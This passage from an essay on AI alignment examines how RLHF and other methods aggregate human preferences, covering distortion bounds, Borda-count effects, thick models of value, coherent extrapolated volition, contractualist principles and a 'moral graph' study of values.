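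We can put this more exactly by writing u for a person's utility and β for how reliably the person's choices follow it:

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in utility. Someone with a β of 3 and a difference of 1 chooses exactly like someone with a β of 1 and a difference of 3. We have to assume something about β to compare the two people, and the simplest assumption is that everyone has the same β. Bentham's smallest noticeable difference relied on a similar assumption. Davidson's objection to it applies here too, and so does List's defence of such assumptions on grounds of simplicity.

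### Sixty people and forty

Suppose everyone has the same β and utilities are comparable across people. Out of a hundred people, sixty slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 0.1 to each of them, and forty strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 0.9 to each of them. The other answer is worth nothing to either group. Total utility is therefore 6 for A and 36 for B. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. The result would be the same if the sixty cared intensely and the forty hardly at all.

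The training does better when people are less reliable:

| β | Comparisons that A wins | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | −0.28 |
| 10 | 44% | −0.25 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.39 |

When β is 10, the sixty choose A only 73% of the time because they hardly mind which answer they get, while the forty almost never choose it. The majority's lapses indicate that it cares less, so B gets the higher reward. As people become more reliable, the lapses disappear, along with the information they gave about how much people care.

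Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe how training an assistant on its users' combined preferences could harm some of them. In their example, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to college, and most of its customers have high incomes. When asked what they want to read, these customers choose other material over information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

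They also proved what the fitted rewards amount to in general. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the answers' rewards put them in the order of their Borda counts, meaning the average rate at which each one beats the others. This brings back a problem from the shared garden. Suppose there is a third answer, C, which the sixty rank last and the forty rank between B and A, and that people always choose what they prefer:

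| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In this case the change happens to favour the people with more at stake. B would still win if the forty barely cared, since all that matters is that they place C between A and B. The sixty could make A win again by pretending to prefer C to B, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way.

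Pooled comparisons sometimes rank answers by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most topics. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people always choose what they prefer, no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they do not conclude that developers should always favour intense minorities.

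### How much comparisons leave out

A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), measures the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. In our example the ratio is 36 to 6 whenever A wins, so the distortion there is at least 6. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the number of comparisons grows without limit.

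If each person supplies only one comparison, then for every method there are cases with many possible answers in which the distortion comes arbitrarily close to

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

or exceeds it. This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and about β/2 from then on.

The proof uses an intense minority that comparisons cannot detect. Let β be 5, and suppose that 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. A member of the minority almost always chooses the special answer, but a choice probability cannot exceed 100%, so most of the preference's strength has no effect on the comparisons. Each member of the majority chooses the other answer only slightly more than half the time, but there are 39 times as many of them. The two effects cancel, so every answer beats every other half the time.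 Yet the special answer has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for each of the others. With one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell which answer is special.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, matches this limit exactly. RLHF does worse. Its distortion can reach roughly β when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β if the model has to stay close to its earlier version. Suppose most of the comparisons involve an answer that the model can hardly ever give. The rewards of the answers it can give then depend mainly on how each did against that answer, rather than against the others.

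In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse a version that limits how extreme the rewards can be, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the model tends to give. If the two match, the distortion is at worst proportional to β, which is the best possible result up to a constant factor. So a developer can avoid the exponential loss by collecting comparisons of the model's own answers, but relying on comparisons still causes some distortion.

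All these results assume that people's utilities are comparable. In slides for a Harvard course, *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Kopec and Wang contrast computer scientists, who often make this assumption and cite distortion as a use for it, with economists and most philosophers, who deny that such comparisons are possible. Distortion requires more comparability than adding utilities does, because a ratio is meaningful only if zero means the same for everyone. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities for both answers, nobody's choices change and B still has the higher total, but the ratio falls from 6 to about 1.3. The theorems therefore show how much welfare a method could lose if there is a common scale, and a critic who accepts premise 5a can agree with every step of the proofs.

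Giving different people different answers can reduce the need for comparisons between people. Suppose half of a model's users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed mixture gives an average of ½, but a model that can tell the users apart can give everyone 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives this example and extends Gölz and colleagues' bound on distortion to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model can give, that group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison from each person, the paper's method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

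Personal answers work well for Paul and Rob because a model can help one of them paint and the other read a balance sheet without deciding who wants help more. But personal answers don't settle what to do when one person's answer affects someone else. Ann and Bob share a garden, so giving them separate advice about what to plant still leaves open what should go in it.

### What the annotators are judging

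Annotators may not be expressing preferences about their own lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers ask them whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. Annotators are therefore judging whether an answer is good of its kind, and they could judge an answer to be an excellent explanation of tax law without wanting to read it. On this account, RLHF has mostly taught models the norms of a role, though its developers describe it as matching human preferences.

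Results from Siththaranjan and colleagues show why it matters which question people were answering. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was less harmful. They trained rewards on each half separately and on both together, and tested them on "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer:

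| Comparisons used | Harmful answer gets the higher reward | Agreement with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward trained on both halves combines judgments on two questions as if they were judgments on one, so a harmful answer can get the higher score if it is very helpful. More comparisons of the same sort wouldn't fix this, because they don't include the reason for each choice. When the researchers had their model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end, the 25.1% fell to 13.4% with little loss of helpfulness.

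Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align each AI system with standards that suit its role. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume too much about what people want, admits that some choices are hard instead of optimising the person's life, lets people's values grow without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. They allow that a reward is adequate for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people will trade time against comfort. It is less suitable for an assistant that helps someone for years, because the person's values may change, as Paul's might at business school.

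The proposal avoids the empty-content objection because it looks for agreement on these standards, which have content that a bare ranking lacks. A defender of preferences can reply that the standards still depend on preferences, since much of what a good assistant does is help people get what they want, and somebody still has to decide what "harm" covers by consulting people who disagree about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the first point, since their assistant still learns what each user prefers. They answer the second by arguing that we needn't weigh everyone's judgement equally. If most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, it may be better to ask the people it affects, who probably know more about it. That seems sensible, but it requires deciding whose judgement is better before aggregating any judgements.

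### Thick models, and how rare they are

Edelman and colleagues want to record the reasons as well. Their "thick models of value" would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without saying which values people should hold. The restrictions are meant to separate love, responsibility or community from fads and addictions. Their main example is a person who wants meaningful connection. A social media platform records this as daily active users, advertisers as views and the stock market as quarterly revenue. None of these measures distinguishes the person from someone who cannot stop scrolling. They also imagine an assistant that is asked about health and learns that its user cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

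They also argue that preferences alone would not be enough, even if we collected more of them. We could ask people to make infinitely many comparisons, so we have to choose among them. To find out whether someone values integrity, we would ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. We can choose those questions only if we already have some idea of what integrity is. Hurley's bare egos had a similar problem, since no number of choices could settle which distinctions they cared about.

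A preference theorist can answer that drawing the line between a value and an addiction takes a substantive judgement, and that people may draw it differently. To an unbeliever, Ivo's devotion to his monument might look like a compulsion. Edelman and colleagues would presumably agree that the judgement is substantive, since they criticise economists for relying on such judgements without admitting it. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

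In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) coded 94 papers to measure how alignment researchers understand values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. They classed 66% of the papers' descriptions of values as thin and 3% as thick. Unusually, one of the best-known papers, on an early OpenAI model, stated openly that the model served "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

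The sample and the coding limit what we can conclude from these figures. The researchers started from four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citations and kept those centrally about value alignment. Three of the four original papers are about training models on human preferences, and the fourth also covers it, so papers citing them are more likely than others to use preferences. Two of five co-authors coded each paper. They agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 52.8% of the time on whether its treatment of values was thick or thin. They put their overall agreement at about 85%, though the figures they list for separate questions average about 70%. The 82% is reasonable evidence about one influential body of work. The 3% suggests that thick descriptions are rare, but it depends on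 a distinction that the coders could not apply consistently.

### What people would want if they knew more

The oldest rival proposal still relies on preferences, but improves them. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, then act where those wishes agreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how anyone could put this into practice. It is also uncertain whether people's wishes would agree.

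Knowing more and thinking faster would correct mistakes like Ahmed's about his train, but might not end the disagreement between Broome's academic and financial adviser. Growing up together might bring them closer, but they could both end up with the academic's values or both with the adviser's, depending on how they grew up. If they agreed because one showed the other something worth caring about, we might trust the result. If they agreed only because they wore each other down, the result would be more like what Zinke's preference adjustment machine produces. To tell these cases apart, we need a view about which changes of mind are improvements, and that view cannot come from the preferences that are changing.

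A defender can reply that the AI would act only on wishes that cohere, so people would not have to agree about everything and the AI would not have to weigh Paul's gains against Rob's. Like the Pareto principle, though, this would leave most choices undecided. Still, the wishes people share may include the most important ones. Nearly everyone would rather that a powerful AI not kill them, and more knowledge seems unlikely to change this. That is a good reason to build the AI so that it doesn't kill people. But these may be only parallel wants, since each person could care only about their own survival.

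### Principles that people could accept

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that people who disagree about morality need principles for AI that all of them could endorse as fair, and that they can find these without settling who is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop a similar view, which they call contractualist, in which the people affected by each kind of system would negotiate its standards. For example, assistants would avoid harmful language, and self-driving cars would obey the rules of the road. Copyright holders might get a veto over a model that writes stories by copying theirs, even if most users would enjoy the stories.

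Contractualists can accept every step of the empty-content argument, because people can agree to a rule without sharing a value or a unit. The patient and the lunch seller, for example, both wanted the hospital to stay open, but for different reasons. Contractualism also has practical advantages. A self-interested company might agree to a rule that also binds its competitors, but it has little reason to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially. When people can't agree, they can often use separate systems, and their disagreement is dangerous mainly when one person's system harms others.

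A defender of preferences will ask why anyone accepts a principle. If people accept it because it gets them more of what they want than they would get without an agreement, then what they agree on depends on their preferences and bargaining power. Binmore's theory had that consequence, and a group with little to offer could get very little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this danger and lean towards a more demanding standard, that principles must be ones no reasonable person could reject. This protects the weak, but it relies on an idea of what is reasonable that some parties may not share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it should at least be easier to agree on principles than on how to rank every outcome or compare everybody's preferences.

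People may agree on principles too easily if the principles are vague. Some developers give their models written rules, and Edelman and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI as examples. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers using a short list of principles, and its judgements replace some of the human comparisons. In a later version, members of the public voted on the list's contents. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the statements with broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing". Paul, Rob, Olga and Neil could all vote for that, but it is as empty as "a good life". Klingefjord and colleagues also object that such lists do not specify which principle takes priority when two conflict.

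### Asking people what they pay attention to

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find values with more content. They hold that a value must be specific enough that "the idea of being shared isn't vacuous", which is close to the test that the two hedonists passed. Following Charles Taylor, they treat values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you want it to be open and intimate, but only intimacy reflects something you value.

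The study recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three hypothetical chatbot questions, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in replying. When people answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It summarised each interview on a "values card", which the participant could edit, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. "Honesty" led to several different cards: one about matching claims to the evidence, one about noticing how others might misunderstand you, and one about speaking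 in a way that feels true to yourself.

To connect the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, a method search engines use to rank web pages. It ranks a value higher if the values it improves on were themselves improvements on others. A value from a woman who had considered an abortion herself rose towards the top, although nobody had told the system to treat her as an expert.

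About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out on top. These figures are impressive for a topic like abortion, though people can like a process without agreeing about its results. Participants also endorsed cards for their own question about equally often whether the cards came from that question (38.2%) or a different one (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards were still general enough to suit almost any question, which would be a milder form of the problem with "the right thing".

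The method does not measure how much one person gains compared with another. Participants compare values, so they need no common unit of satisfaction. A defender of preferences can reply that the result is still a vote, since one value counts as wiser than another in the graph because most of the people asked preferred it after reading a story. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves the process open to the model's biases. All the participants were American, and people in other countries might have ranked some pairs of values the other way.

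The interview also removes some disagreement before the voting starts. Participants who disagree about whether abortion is murder may well both care about helping a frightened girl find someone wise to talk to. But they still disagree about abortion, and the chatbot may have to say something about it. In about 4% of cases, two values conflicted and no third value reconciled them. The researchers left these conflicts out of the graph, so a model trained on it would have to use its own discretion.
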